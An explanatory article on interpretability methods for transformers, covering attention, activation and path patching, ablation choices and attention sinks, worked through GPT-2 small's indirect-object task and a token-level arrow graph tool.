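# Visualising causal information flow in transformer models

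## The model as a network of connections, and the example task

An information-flow graph is a diagram of how a neural network carries out a particular task. Each arrow represents a connection along which information can travel, and its number, thickness or colour shows how much the task depends on that connection. Researchers draw these graphs mainly for transformers, the main architecture behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. To measure how much the task depends on a connection, they cut or alter it while the model processes a prompt, then measure whether the model's answer gets better or worse.

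A model's answers are weak evidence of how it arrived at them. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined ten training runs of one language model that differed only in their random seed. Two of the runs scored 99% and 97% on the same task, but in one of them a single attention head (a component that copies information from earlier words to later ones) was enough to carry the answer, and in the other it took five. Anyone who wants to predict how a model will behave on unfamiliar input, or to check for a hidden mechanism behind good behaviour, therefore has to examine how it produces its answers as well as the answers themselves. This is the subject of mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of how a model computes its output.

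### From text to logits

The example prompt is the unfinished sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. This prompt has fourteen tokens, one for each word and one for the comma, each at its own token position. The model looks up a learned vector (a list of numbers) for each token and adds another vector that encodes the position. The result is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at each position that every later part of the model reads from and adds to.

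The stream then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains a set of attention heads followed by a block called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and much of this research uses, has twelve layers with twelve attention heads each.

An attention head moves information between positions. At every position it multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query q, a key k and a value v. To decide how much position i should draw on an earlier position j, the head takes the dot product of i's query and j's key and divides it by the square root of d, the length of those vectors. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

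Aᵢⱼ = softmax over j of (qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

These weights are the attention pattern. Aᵢⱼ is the share of position i's attention that goes to position j, and in models like GPT-2 j can never be later than i. The head then averages the value vectors using these weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix W_O, and adds the result to the residual stream at i:

outputᵢ = W_O Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ

Queries and keys determine where a head's information comes from, while the value and output matrices determine what the head copies and in what form. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) stresses that these are separable questions. Attention points backwards from i to j, but the information travels forwards from j to i, which is the direction of the arrows in an information-flow graph.

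The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector there by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the stream. Because it cannot move information between positions, every path between two words in the prompt goes through an attention head.

After the last layer, the model rescales the vector at the final position and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. This gives a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

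### Why any component can reach any later one

Heads and MLPs only add to the residual stream, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all the components so far. A head in layer 8 takes this sum as its input. The output of a head in layer 2 is one of the terms, so nothing in layers 3 to 7 has to relay it.

Elhage and colleagues call this link a "virtual weight". It is the product of the matrix with which the earlier component writes and the matrix with which the later one reads, and it gives the strength and form of their direct connection. Researchers can therefore treat a transformer as a computational graph, with components as nodes and an edge from each component to every later one that its output can reach.

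*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) points out that only the stretch between a write and a read is linear. The attention softmax and the MLP's nonlinear function stay inside the nodes, so knowing every edge would still leave part of the computation unexplained. Transformers also rescale the residual stream before each component reads it, and the scale depends on everything in the sum. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found this a minor problem in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, because swapping one component's output barely changed the final scale. They warn that treating the scale as fixed may fail when researchers set components in the last few layers to zero, because those layers contribute most of the total.

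An edge in the computational graph also means only that one component could affect another. Each head writes into a small part of a stream with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and two heads that use different parts may have no effect on each other. Most of the work is finding which edges a task uses. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) counts about 590,000 edges for GPT-2 small on short prompts like the one above, and over 25 million for Llama-3-8B.

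### Words as nodes, or components as nodes

Researchers diagram this machinery in two different ways. In one, the nodes are components. Li and Subramani (2026) note in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that these are usually heads and MLP blocks, though some work uses single neurons or learned features. An edge means that one component's output feeds another's input. Researchers often split each edge entering an attention head into three, for the head's query, key and value. A circuit is a subset of this graph that accounts for some behaviour.

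In the other diagram, the nodes are positions in the text. *Information Flow Routes* (2024) uses one node for each token position at each stage of the model, and its edges are the model's operations. Combining all the layers gives a simpler version, with one node per token and one arrow per pair of tokens. The fourteen-token prompt has 91 such pairs, few enough to draw beside the sentence. However, each arrow represents everything that all 144 heads of GPT-2 small carry from one token to the other, so it may hide several mechanisms, some of which may work against each other.

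A component graph separates the heads but may not show which words they connect. A graph with a copy of every component at every position does both, but its 590,000 edges are too many to read as a whole.

### The indirect object task

The standard test case for these methods is indirect object identification, or IOI. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) chose the task because it has a simple solution: find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the other. They built their prompts from 15 sentence templates, filled with random names, places and objects.

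Five positions matter, and their labels recur throughout the literature. "Mary" is IO, the indirect object. The first "John" is S1, for subject, and "went", the next token, is S1+1. The second "John" is S2. The final "to", where the model makes its prediction, is END.

To score the model, Wang and colleagues used the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. It has a direct reading in terms of probability:

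logit(Mary) − logit(John) = ln [P(Mary) / P(John)]

Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 and gave the correct name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. On a prompt with a logit difference of 3.56, "Mary" is about 35 times as probable as "John". The logit difference also suits a model built from sums because, with the final rescaling held fixed, it is a sum of contributions from each component, some of which are negative.

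The right name got an average probability of 49%, and the logit difference ignores the other half or so, which went to other tokens. A component that makes the model favour names in general raises both logits equally, so it doesn't affect the difference. The score therefore measures how the model chooses between Mary and John, but not why it produces a name at all.

### The known route from "Mary" to the answer

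Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits and identified 26 attention heads that perform most of this task. They mainly used path patching, which replaces the signal on chosen routes between components with the signal from a different prompt. Five classes of head form the main route.

Previous-token heads at "went" attend one position back, to the first "John", and add information about it to the stream at "went". At the second "John" (S2), induction heads attend to positions whose preceding token matches the current one. The added information gives "went" a matching key, so these heads attend there and copy information to S2. Elhage and colleagues had found induction heads in small models, where they help to continue repeated text by making "B" more likely after a second "A" if "A B" appeared earlier. In the IOI task, their output instead marks where the first "John" was. Duplicate-token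 heads supply much the same information more directly, by attending from the second "John" to the first.

S-inhibition heads then carry the result from S2 to END. There it changes the queries of the name-mover heads, which would otherwise be likely to attend to "John" as well. The name-mover heads therefore attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name towards the output.

The S-inhibition heads carry mainly the position of the first "John" and, to a lesser extent, the name itself. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of these heads with their output on altered sentences, which reversed the position cue, the name cue, or both. Reversing the position alone took the average logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, while reversing the name alone only reduced it to 1.77. Reversing both took it to −3.16, so the model favoured "John" about as strongly as it had favoured "Mary".

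A graph with words as nodes should therefore contain at least five arrows, all of them helpful. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, with both numbered from zero.

| Expected arrow | Heads behind it | What travels |
|---|---|---|
| S1 → S1+1 ("John" to "went") | previous-token heads 2.2, 4.11 | which token came just before |
| S1 → S2 ("John" to "John") | duplicate-token heads 0.1, 3.0 | that the name is a repeat, and where it first stood |
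| S1+1 → S2 ("went" to "John") | induction heads 5.5, 6.9 | the same, by the longer path |
| S2 → END ("John" to "to") | S-inhibition heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | which name and position to avoid |
| IO → END ("Mary" to "to") | name-mover heads 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | the name "Mary" |

The interaction between S-inhibition heads and name-movers is an essential step, but it has no arrow here because it happens entirely at END, where the S-inhibition heads write and the name-movers form their queries. A component graph shows it as an edge from the S-inhibition heads to the name-movers.

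The five arrows are a good but rough benchmark for a new method. Wang and colleagues concentrated on attention heads and left the MLPs largely unexplained, although the model fails the task if all the MLPs after the first layer are removed. The arrows also depend on the order of the names. If the sentence begins "When John and Mary went", the third arrow starts from "and", the token after the first "John". *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt and found that GPT-2 small's circuits cluster by name order, even though they share many signals.

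### Why an attention map is not enough

It seems easier to get such arrows by drawing one wherever Aᵢⱼ is large, since the model computes the attention pattern anyway and no experiments are needed. Early studies of transformers did much the same, and the maps often looked sensible, with verbs linked to their objects and pronouns to the people they referred to.

But a weight is only one factor in what a head moves. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, split the contribution of position j to a head's output at position i into three:

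contribution = Aᵢⱼ × (size of j's value vector ÷ size of the output) × cosine of the angle between them

Here the value vector is the one after multiplication by W_O. A large attention weight on a very small value vector contributes little, and the contribution is negative if the angle is more than 90°. The usual example of a large weight on a small vector is the first token of a text. Heads tend to put a lot of weight there when nothing else in the text matches, and *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found that the value vector at that position is typically 3 to 10 times smaller than others in the same head. Cunningham and Muça Cirone also ranked tokens by several measures of importance and removed them in that order. Raw attention weight was the worst guide to how much the model's predictions would worsen.

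Even a perfect account of what one head moves would leave out where the information came from and what happens to it afterwards. The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", but the most important information they pick up there is the position of the first "John", which earlier heads moved there. An attention map of these heads has no strong line to the first "John". GPT-2 small also has negative name-mover heads, which look like the name-movers on an attention map because they attend to names in the same way, but they push the logits in the opposite direction.

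The wider dispute is older than the IOI work. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, worked mostly with recurrent networks. They constructed attention weights very different from the ones a model had learned and got effectively the same predictions. Randomly shuffling the learned weights often changed the predictions little, too. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, trace the turn towards experiments on attention heads to such findings, including cases where researchers deleted heads with high attention weights and the model's performance barely dropped. An attention map can suggest which connections to test, but only an intervention can show that the answer depends on one of them.

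## Interventions that cut or replace a connection

An intervention is an edit to a model's internal values while it processes a prompt. Researchers run the model on the same prompt with and without the edit, then compare the outputs. Nothing else differs between the two runs, so the edit must have caused any difference in the outputs.

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, drew on that comparison when they applied these experiments to transformer language models. Causal mediation analysis measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step. In their example, a drug gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which also affects their recovery. The drug therefore affects recovery both directly and through the aspirin. In a language model, the intermediate step is an attention head or a neuron.

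Vig and colleagues used the test prompt "The nurse said that". The model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio rose to 13.1. To find out how much of that change passed through one component, they left "nurse" in the prompt and set only that component to the value it takes for "man". On a related set of sentences, doing this to ten of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads had as much effect as doing it to all of them.

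In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used a similar experiment, causal tracing, to look for stored facts. They ran GPT-2 XL on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", then ran the same prompts with random noise added to the vectors for "The Space Needle". In a third run, they kept the noise but restored the residual stream at one position and layer to its original value. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only the state at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points.

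Causal tracing locates information in a model. To find where that information moves, *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) introduces attention knockout, which stops one token position from attending to another. On prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", stopping the last token from attending to the subject over a few neighbouring layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60% when those layers were in the middle or upper part of the model. Blocking its attention to the other words lowered the probability by 35–45%, at earlier layers, which suggests that the last token collects the relation ("is owned by") before it collects the subject. *WISH* (Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) applies attention knockout to models that describe images, to find the heads that link a generated word to part of the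 picture.

### Cutting attention between two tokens

There are two ways to stop position i from attending to position j, and they affect the rest of the head differently. Suppose a head at position i attends to three tokens with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and we want to block the token with weight 0.3.

One option is to wait until the softmax has produced the weights and then set Aᵢⱼ to zero. The weights become 0.5, 0 and 0.2, which add up to only 0.7. The other is to set the score for that pair to minus infinity before the softmax. The softmax turns this into a weight of zero and makes the remaining weights add up to one again, so each of them grows:

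A′ᵢₖ = Aᵢₖ / (1 − Aᵢⱼ) for every k other than j

The example becomes about 0.71, 0 and 0.29. Geva and colleagues and Wahba and colleagues both mask the score in this way.

A little algebra shows what each version does to the head's output:

zeroing: change = −Aᵢⱼ W_O vⱼ

masking: change = [Aᵢⱼ / (1 − Aᵢⱼ)] × (outputᵢ − W_O vⱼ)

Zeroing the attention weight on token j subtracts exactly what j contributed, but it leaves the head's total output smaller than usual, which may affect later layers. Masking j keeps the total weight at one by increasing the weight on every other token, so the measured effect mixes the loss of j with extra information from elsewhere. If 95% of the head's attention was on j, masking multiplies the other weights by 20. If j's value vector matches the head's average, masking doesn't change the head's output. Masking also fails for the first token, which can attend only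 to itself.

In a graph with one arrow per pair of words, cutting an arrow usually means blocking attention between those two words in every head and layer. This removes only the direct connection. If the final "to" can't attend to "Mary", it can still receive information about Mary through "and" or "gave", if either picked it up in an earlier layer. Limiting the cut to a window of layers, as Geva and colleagues did, shows in which layers the direct connection matters, but leaves it open in the others.

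Scaling is a gentler version of zeroing:

A′ᵢⱼ = α Aᵢⱼ

Scaling a connection by a factor α weakens it when α is between 0 and 1, strengthens it when α is above 1, and removes it when α = 0. Testing several values gives a curve of performance against α, whereas removal alone gives a single number. If performance already falls at α = 0.9, the fall can't be due to the unusual state that complete removal creates.

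A blunter edit hides a whole prefix from position i:

A′ᵢₖ = 0 for every k ≤ j

When the text up to the comma is masked for the final "to", that token can attend only to "John gave a book to". However, the second "John" attended to the first clause in earlier layers, so its representation still contains information from that clause. A stricter version runs the model on the second clause alone and uses the keys and values from that run. This also removes the indirect information, but it moves every remaining word to an earlier position.

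### Replacing what one token reads from another

Researchers can also keep a connection but send the wrong information along it, using a corrupted prompt. This prompt has the same structure as the clean one but lacks the information the task needs. An example is "When Felix and Sarah went to the store, Diego gave a book to". It has the same number of tokens as the Mary and John sentence, but no name appears twice, so it has no single right answer.

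To test the pair (i, j), run the corrupted prompt and save each head's key and value at position j, written kⱼᶜ and vⱼᶜ. Then run the clean prompt. When a head computes its output at position i, give it the corrupted key and value for j and the clean ones for everything else:

A′ᵢₖ = softmax over k of (qᵢ · k′ₖ / √d), where k′ⱼ = kⱼᶜ and every other key is clean

output′ᵢ = W_O (A′ᵢⱼ vⱼᶜ + Σₖ≠ⱼ A′ᵢₖ vₖ)

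All other positions still use the clean version of j. For the arrow from the second "John" to "to", the final position keeps its own query but receives Diego's key and value in place of John's. These contain no information about a repeated name, so the S-inhibition heads have nothing useful to read from them.

The attention weights still add up to one, and every key and value comes from an ordinary sentence. But the result depends on what the corrupted prompt changes. "When" comes before the first name, and a token's keys and values depend only on that token and earlier ones, so those of "When" are identical in both runs. Its outgoing arrows are therefore zero even if the model relies on it heavily. The two prompts must also line up token by token, which is easy for names in a template but hard for a page of text.

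### Activation patching in two directions

The edit above is a special case of activation patching, which can replace any internal value in one run with the value from a run on another prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes noising from denoising. Noising inserts a corrupted value into a run on the clean prompt, which tests whether the clean value was necessary for the behaviour. Denoising inserts a clean value into a run on the corrupted prompt, which tests whether that value is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Causal tracing is denoising, and cutting an arrow in a normal run is closer to noising.

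Corrupting a head and restoring it can lead to opposite conclusions about whether the head matters. If either of two heads can supply the right name, the model still answers correctly when one is corrupted, but restoring just one in a corrupted run also recovers the answer. If the task needs both heads, corrupting either one breaks the answer, and restoring only one doesn't recover it.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, worked out how the two measurements relate. Write Y(prompt, M) for the model's score, here the logit difference, with a component M set to its value on the clean or the corrupted prompt. Then:

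total effect = Y(clean, clean) − Y(corrupted, corrupted)

denoising effect = Y(corrupted, clean) − Y(corrupted, corrupted)

noising effect = Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted)

direct effect = Y(clean, corrupted) − Y(corrupted, corrupted)

In this setting the indirect effect is the part that passes through M, and the direct effect is the part that goes around it. Noising and denoising are both attempts to measure the indirect effect. They differ by an interaction term, which is how much M's influence depends on what the rest of the model is doing:

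noising effect = denoising effect + interaction

total effect = denoising effect + direct effect + interaction

Suppose the logit difference is 3.6 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Corrupting one head in the clean run lowers it to 2.0, so the head's importance measured by noising is 1.6. Restoring that head in the corrupted run raises it to 0.5, so its importance measured by denoising is 0.5. The direct effect, which bypasses the head, is 2.0. The remaining 1.1 of the 3.6 total comes from the interaction between the head and the other paths.

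The gap can change how attention heads rank. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked every head in GPT-2 small both ways on the IOI task. The rankings had a correlation of 0.919 when the corrupted prompt only swapped the two names, and 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium the correlation fell to 0.15. They explain this pattern mathematically by showing that the interaction depends on how far the corruption moves the component, how far it moves everything else, and how strongly the later layers curve between those states. Corrupted prompts that stay close to the clean one therefore give more consistent scores, though they test less.

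Effects also aren't additive across components. Replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, while replacing only the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered it by about 4.7. The net effect of also replacing the other 118 heads was therefore to make the drop smaller, which a list of single-head scores would not show.

### Path patching

Activation patching changes a component's output for every later component that reads it. Path patching restricts the change to chosen routes, so it can test one edge of the component graph. Wang and colleagues needed this to show that the S-inhibition heads act on the name-movers' queries. Their procedure has a sender (one head) and a set of receivers (say, the queries of the name-mover heads), and takes four runs:

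1. Run the corrupted prompt and save every head's output.
2. Run the clean prompt and save every head's output.
3. Run the clean prompt again with the sender set to its corrupted output and every other head frozen at its clean output. Let the MLPs recompute. Save the values the receivers would have had.
4. Run the clean prompt once more with the receivers set to those saved values and everything after them computed normally. Compare the logit difference with that of the normal run.

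Freezing the other heads isolates the edge, because otherwise the sender's corrupted output could change a third head, which could then change the receiver. Wang and colleagues let the MLPs recompute, so a route from sender to receiver through an MLP still counts as part of the edge. They averaged each result over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

*Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) leaves out the freezing, so its score covers the sender's whole effect on the output through the receiver, including effects that pass through heads in between. The score is a reasonable way to rank pairs of heads, but, as the paper points out, a high score doesn't establish that the two communicate directly. An arrow from this method may therefore look the same as one from Wang and colleagues' method but mean something different.

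Meng and colleagues had already used a similar idea to separate the roles of attention and MLPs. They restored a clean state but froze the later MLPs at that position at their values from the corrupted run. Restoring states in the lowest layers then no longer recovered the answer, so the effect of those states must have passed through the frozen MLPs. Freezing the attention blocks instead did not have this effect.

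"Direct effect" has two meanings in this literature. In mediation analysis, it is the part of a prompt's effect that avoids a component. Researchers who study circuits usually mean the part of a component's own effect that goes straight to the logits without passing through later components. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) measures this second kind by subtracting the component's corrupted output and adding its clean output at the very end of the residual stream, just before the final rescaling, so the swap does not affect any later layer. The paper defines the total effect as the result of patching the component as usual, and the indirect effect as the total minus the direct effect. A name-mover head's effect is mostly direct, while an S-inhibition head's effect is largely indirect because it works mainly through the name-movers.

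### What to put in place of a removed value

Every ablation has to put something where the original value was. Even deletion is a choice, because a component that writes nothing writes a vector of zeros. The main options remove different things:

| Ablation | Replacement | What it removes | What it leaves or adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | a vector of zeros | everything, including the component's usual average | no information, but possibly a value that later layers never normally receive |
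| Mean | the average over a reference set of prompts | whatever varies across the set | whatever is constant across it |
| Resampled | the value from another prompt, picked at random | information about this prompt | a definite message about the wrong prompt |
| Counterfactual | the value from a matched corrupted prompt | only what differs between the two prompts | everything the two prompts share |
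| Optimal | the constant that does least harm on the task | information about this prompt | whatever constant signal helps most |

Wang and colleagues rejected zero ablation because later components may rely on a head's average output as a fixed bias in their calculations, and it gave noisy results when they tried it. They replaced outputs with their mean instead. Every ordinary IOI prompt repeats a name, so averaging a duplicate-token head's output over those prompts would have preserved the information that a name was repeated. They therefore averaged over sentences with three different names. They also averaged within each template, so that each position always held the same part of speech and the mean preserved grammatical information.

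Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two ways in which a replacement can hurt performance. Deletion is the loss of what the component knew about the prompt. Spoofing is the harm done by the new value itself, which may make the model treat the prompt as a different one or may clash with everything else in the stream. Only deletion shows how much the model needed the component. They propose replacing the component's output A with the constant that minimises the damage:

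a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(output with A set to a, normal output)

Here L measures how far the ablated model's predictions are from its normal ones. Gradient descent finds a good approximation to a*. Replacing the output with a random value unrelated to the prompt cannot give a lower average loss than a*, because the result is an average of the losses for different constants, and a* has the lowest of those losses.

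Li and Janson measured the loss under each ablation method for every head and MLP in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 33.0% of the loss under mean ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 11.1% of that under zero ablation. All four methods remove all the information about the individual prompt from the component's output, so the difference must come from spoofing. By this measure, about nine tenths of the loss from zero-ablating a typical component is not due to the removal of information.

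Counterfactual ablation came much closer to optimal ablation, whose loss was a median of 88.9% of the counterfactual loss. The two methods also ranked components similarly, with a correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.590 between zero and counterfactual ablation. This supports using matched corrupted prompts where they exist. Optimal ablation doesn't need such prompts, but it needs a separate optimisation for each component and task. It also shares the weakness that Wang and colleagues saw in mean ablation. A constant fitted to ordinary IOI prompts can carry any information that is true of all of them, including the fact that one name repeats.

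Another option is to add random noise, as causal tracing does. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compares this with swapping in a different word. Adding noise to the second "John" cut the average probability of the right name from 0.481 to 0.129, so noise does remove information. But the noisy vector doesn't correspond to any word, whereas swapping in a different word leaves a sentence the model could really encounter.

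The choice between zero and counterfactual ablation also applies to the arrows between words. Setting Aᵢⱼ to zero is a zero ablation of the message from j to i, and patching in a corrupted key and value is a counterfactual ablation. Li and Janson's figures are a reason to distrust a graph that relies on zeroing alone, though how much the choice changes a finished circuit is a separate question.

### Collateral damage

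Collateral damage is a change in output caused by disrupting the model in general rather than by removing task information. It is the main reason an arrow can appear where no relevant information flows. Spoofing is one source, and cutting attention adds others.

Words near the start of the prompt are especially sensitive to cuts. In the example, "and" can attend only to "When", "Mary" and itself, so blocking one of the three drastically changes the information available to it. The change also affects everything later in the sentence that uses "and". The final "to" can attend to fourteen positions, so it usually loses less from a single cut.

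A similar problem arises with early layers, because the rest of the network builds on them and blocking them could hurt factual recall even if they have no special role in it. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) blocks the output of whole attention or MLP blocks instead of using causal tracing, which it argues does not suppress attention enough. It finds that in Qwen models, early attention layers contribute more to factual recall at the last subject token than the MLPs do, contrary to the earlier results for GPT models. That may be a true difference between the families, or it may result from the later layers' dependence on the early ones.

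The most specific hazard is the attention sink, an early token, usually the first, that receives attention a head does not need for other tokens. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) survey more than 200 studies of it in *Attention Sink in Transformers*. A common explanation is that softmax makes a head's attention weights add up to one, so the head must put weight on some token even when none is relevant. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) supports this with small models whose task requires a computation only when a trigger token appears. The softmax models put almost all their attention on the first position when the trigger was absent. Models whose attention weights need not add up to one reached similar accuracy without forming a sink.

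Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, measured the sink in GPT-2 small, the model of the running example. Outside the first three layers and the last, where sinks are weaker, tokens in the second half of a text gave an average of 56% of their attention to the first position. Erasing the first token's identity did not change this figure, but replacing the first position's position vector with the second's cut it to under 2%. So "When" is the sink in the example prompt because it comes first, and any other word in its place would be the sink too.

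Attention sinks matter for every intervention on attention. Suppose a head is inactive on a prompt and gives 56% of its attention to the first token, "When". Masking that connection makes every other weight about 2.3 times as large, so the head starts to copy information from other words into the residual stream. Zeroing the weight without rescaling the others does less harm here, since the value vector at the first position is usually small. Hiding a prefix also hides the sink, because every prefix includes the first token. Patching from a corrupted prompt that also starts with "When" leaves the sink's own key and value unchanged.

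Comparing interventions helps to identify collateral damage, but not conclusively. If an arrow appears when researchers zero the attention but disappears when they patch in values from a corrupted prompt, it may be a result of damage caused by zeroing. It may also represent real information that patching can't detect because both prompts share it, such as the grammar of the sentence.

### Internal states outside the normal range

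Patching can put a model into an abnormal internal state, even though it uses only values that the model itself produced. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple geometric example. If a model's normal states for some category fill a disc of radius r around the origin, the points (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the origin and therefore outside the disc. The paper proves that enough such swaps will produce a state outside the normal region, for almost any shape that region might have. It also reports the effect in practice, with three common methods of editing language models' internal states.

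When a state leaves the normal region in a direction that later layers ignore, the departure doesn't affect the output, and Grant and colleagues call it harmless. They call a case "pernicious" when the abnormal state activates a pathway that normal text never uses, so that the model gives the expected answer for the wrong reason or changes its behaviour in a way the experiment doesn't test for. Whether a divergence does harm also depends on the claim, since a state that leaves the final answer intact can still mislead someone who wants to know what one particular layer does.

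One response is to measure how unusual the patched state is. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score outputs during training, compares each patched value with the component's normal spread of values. It marks a patch as probably spurious if the value is far from normal and the patch has a sizeable effect.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, found that an internal state's distance from normal is a poor guide to whether an intervention succeeded for the wrong reason. They added hidden pathways to four language models of up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt, so the models answered as before, but an abnormal internal state could switch them on. By switching the pathways off, Liu and Chen identified exactly which of 1.4 million interventions had succeeded only because of them. They then tested whether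 various warning signs picked out these false successes, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a pronoun task, distance from the nearest normal state scored between 0.21 and 0.46, meaning that the false successes tended to be closer to normal than the true ones.

A test further along in the model worked better. Liu and Chen kept the later neurons within their normal range for the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. The test scored 0.82 or more when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons out of their range. When each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal, the test scored 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models, and no version of it was reliable for such cases.

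The hidden pathways were artificial, so the experiment shows that the problem is possible and hard to spot, not that it is common. In unaltered GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range, but in Qwen2.5-7B the figure reached about 30% on a grammar task. Those cases came from a method that uses training to find a direction in the residual stream that changes the answer, excluding the most obvious directions. Such a search will use any route that works, however unusual. Ordinary patching copies a value from another run without optimising anything, so it does not favour unusual routes in this way.

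This gives some reassurance about graphs built by patching, including the one for GPT-2 small. It is less informative about graphs built by cutting attention, because Liu and Chen's interventions all replaced or shifted the residual stream at one position, and none blocked a head from attending to a word.

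## From measured effects to green and red arrows between tokens

Cutting or replacing one connection gives one number for that connection's effect. Drawing a graph requires numbers for many connections and a rule for choosing which ones to show. In 2023 a small team spent a week building a tool that did this for pairs of tokens, with green arrows for helpful connections and red arrows for harmful ones. The team acknowledged that the work lacked formal rigour, but it is still a useful worked example because they tried the tool on the Mary and John sentence, where Wang and colleagues had already traced the main route to the answer.

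### From scores to arrows

The method has six steps:

1. Choose a prompt and a metric. Here these are the Mary and John sentence and the logit difference.
2. Run the model normally and record the metric.
3. Choose an earlier token j and a later token i. Run the model again while cutting or replacing what i reads from j, in every attention head of every layer.
4. Subtract the new value of the metric from the normal one. The result is the effect score of the connection j → i.
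5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every pair of tokens.
6. Keep the ten scores that are largest in absolute value. Draw a green arrow for each positive score and a red arrow for each negative one.

The sentence has 91 pairs of different tokens, or 105 if each token's attention to itself counts as a pair, so the whole graph takes about a hundred runs of GPT-2 small.

The scores in this table are invented to show the arithmetic. The normal logit difference is 3.5. The table covers six connections to keep it short, and only the top four are drawn.

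| Connection | Logit difference without it | Effect score | In the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" → "to" | 0.9 | +2.6 | green |
| second "John" → "to" | 2.3 | +1.2 | green |
| first "John" → "to" | 4.2 | −0.7 | red |
| "went" → second "John" | 3.1 | +0.4 | green |
| first "John" → second "John" | 3.4 | +0.1 | left out |
| "store" → "to" | 3.5 | 0.0 | left out |

Because the logit difference is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, removing a connection with score s divides the odds of "Mary" against "John" by eˢ. Cutting the first arrow in the table would divide those odds by about 13, and cutting the red one would double them. Cutting an arrow with a score of 0.1 would lower them by only about 10%.

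Sorting by absolute value keeps the red arrow, with its score of −0.7, in the graph. Sorting by raw score would put it at the bottom, below connections that have no effect. The limit of ten keeps the graph readable, but ten arrows appear whether or not ten connections matter, and a large spurious score can push out a small genuine one.

### The Mary and John sentence

The team first set the attention weights to zero after the softmax, which they preferred to masking because it leaves the other weights unchanged.

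Four of the five expected arrows were among the top ten: "Mary" to the final "to", the first "John" to "went", "went" to the second "John", and the second "John" to "to". The fifth, from the first "John" to the second, had the right sign but a score of only 0.1. This direct connection was probably unnecessary because information could still take the longer route through "went".

The most interesting of the other six arrows was a red one from the first "John" to the final token, "to". When the final token could not attend to the first "John", the model favoured "Mary" more strongly. The team suggested that a name-mover head was copying "John" from that position, which would raise the logit of the wrong name.

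An arrow from "gave" to "to" was harder to interpret. "Mary" would also be a reasonable next word after "John gave", so the model may do some of the same computation at "gave" as at the end. The team also thought the arrow might be a sign of collateral damage.

The last four arrows involved "and". Two came into it, from "When" and "Mary", and two went out of it, one to each "John". The known circuit doesn't explain them, and the team suspected collateral damage again, because "and" comes so early in the sentence.

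They then repeated the experiment with keys and values from the corrupted prompt about Felix, Sarah and Diego. The stray arrows around "and" dropped out of the top ten, and the graph matched the known circuit more closely.

The arrow from "When" was bound to vanish, since that word comes before the first altered name. The disappearance of the arrows from "and" to each "John" is more informative, because the model's internal state at "and" may contain information about the name before it. The corrupted prompt could therefore have changed the result, but it made little difference. The large scores under zeroing must therefore reflect mostly collateral damage or something the two prompts share.

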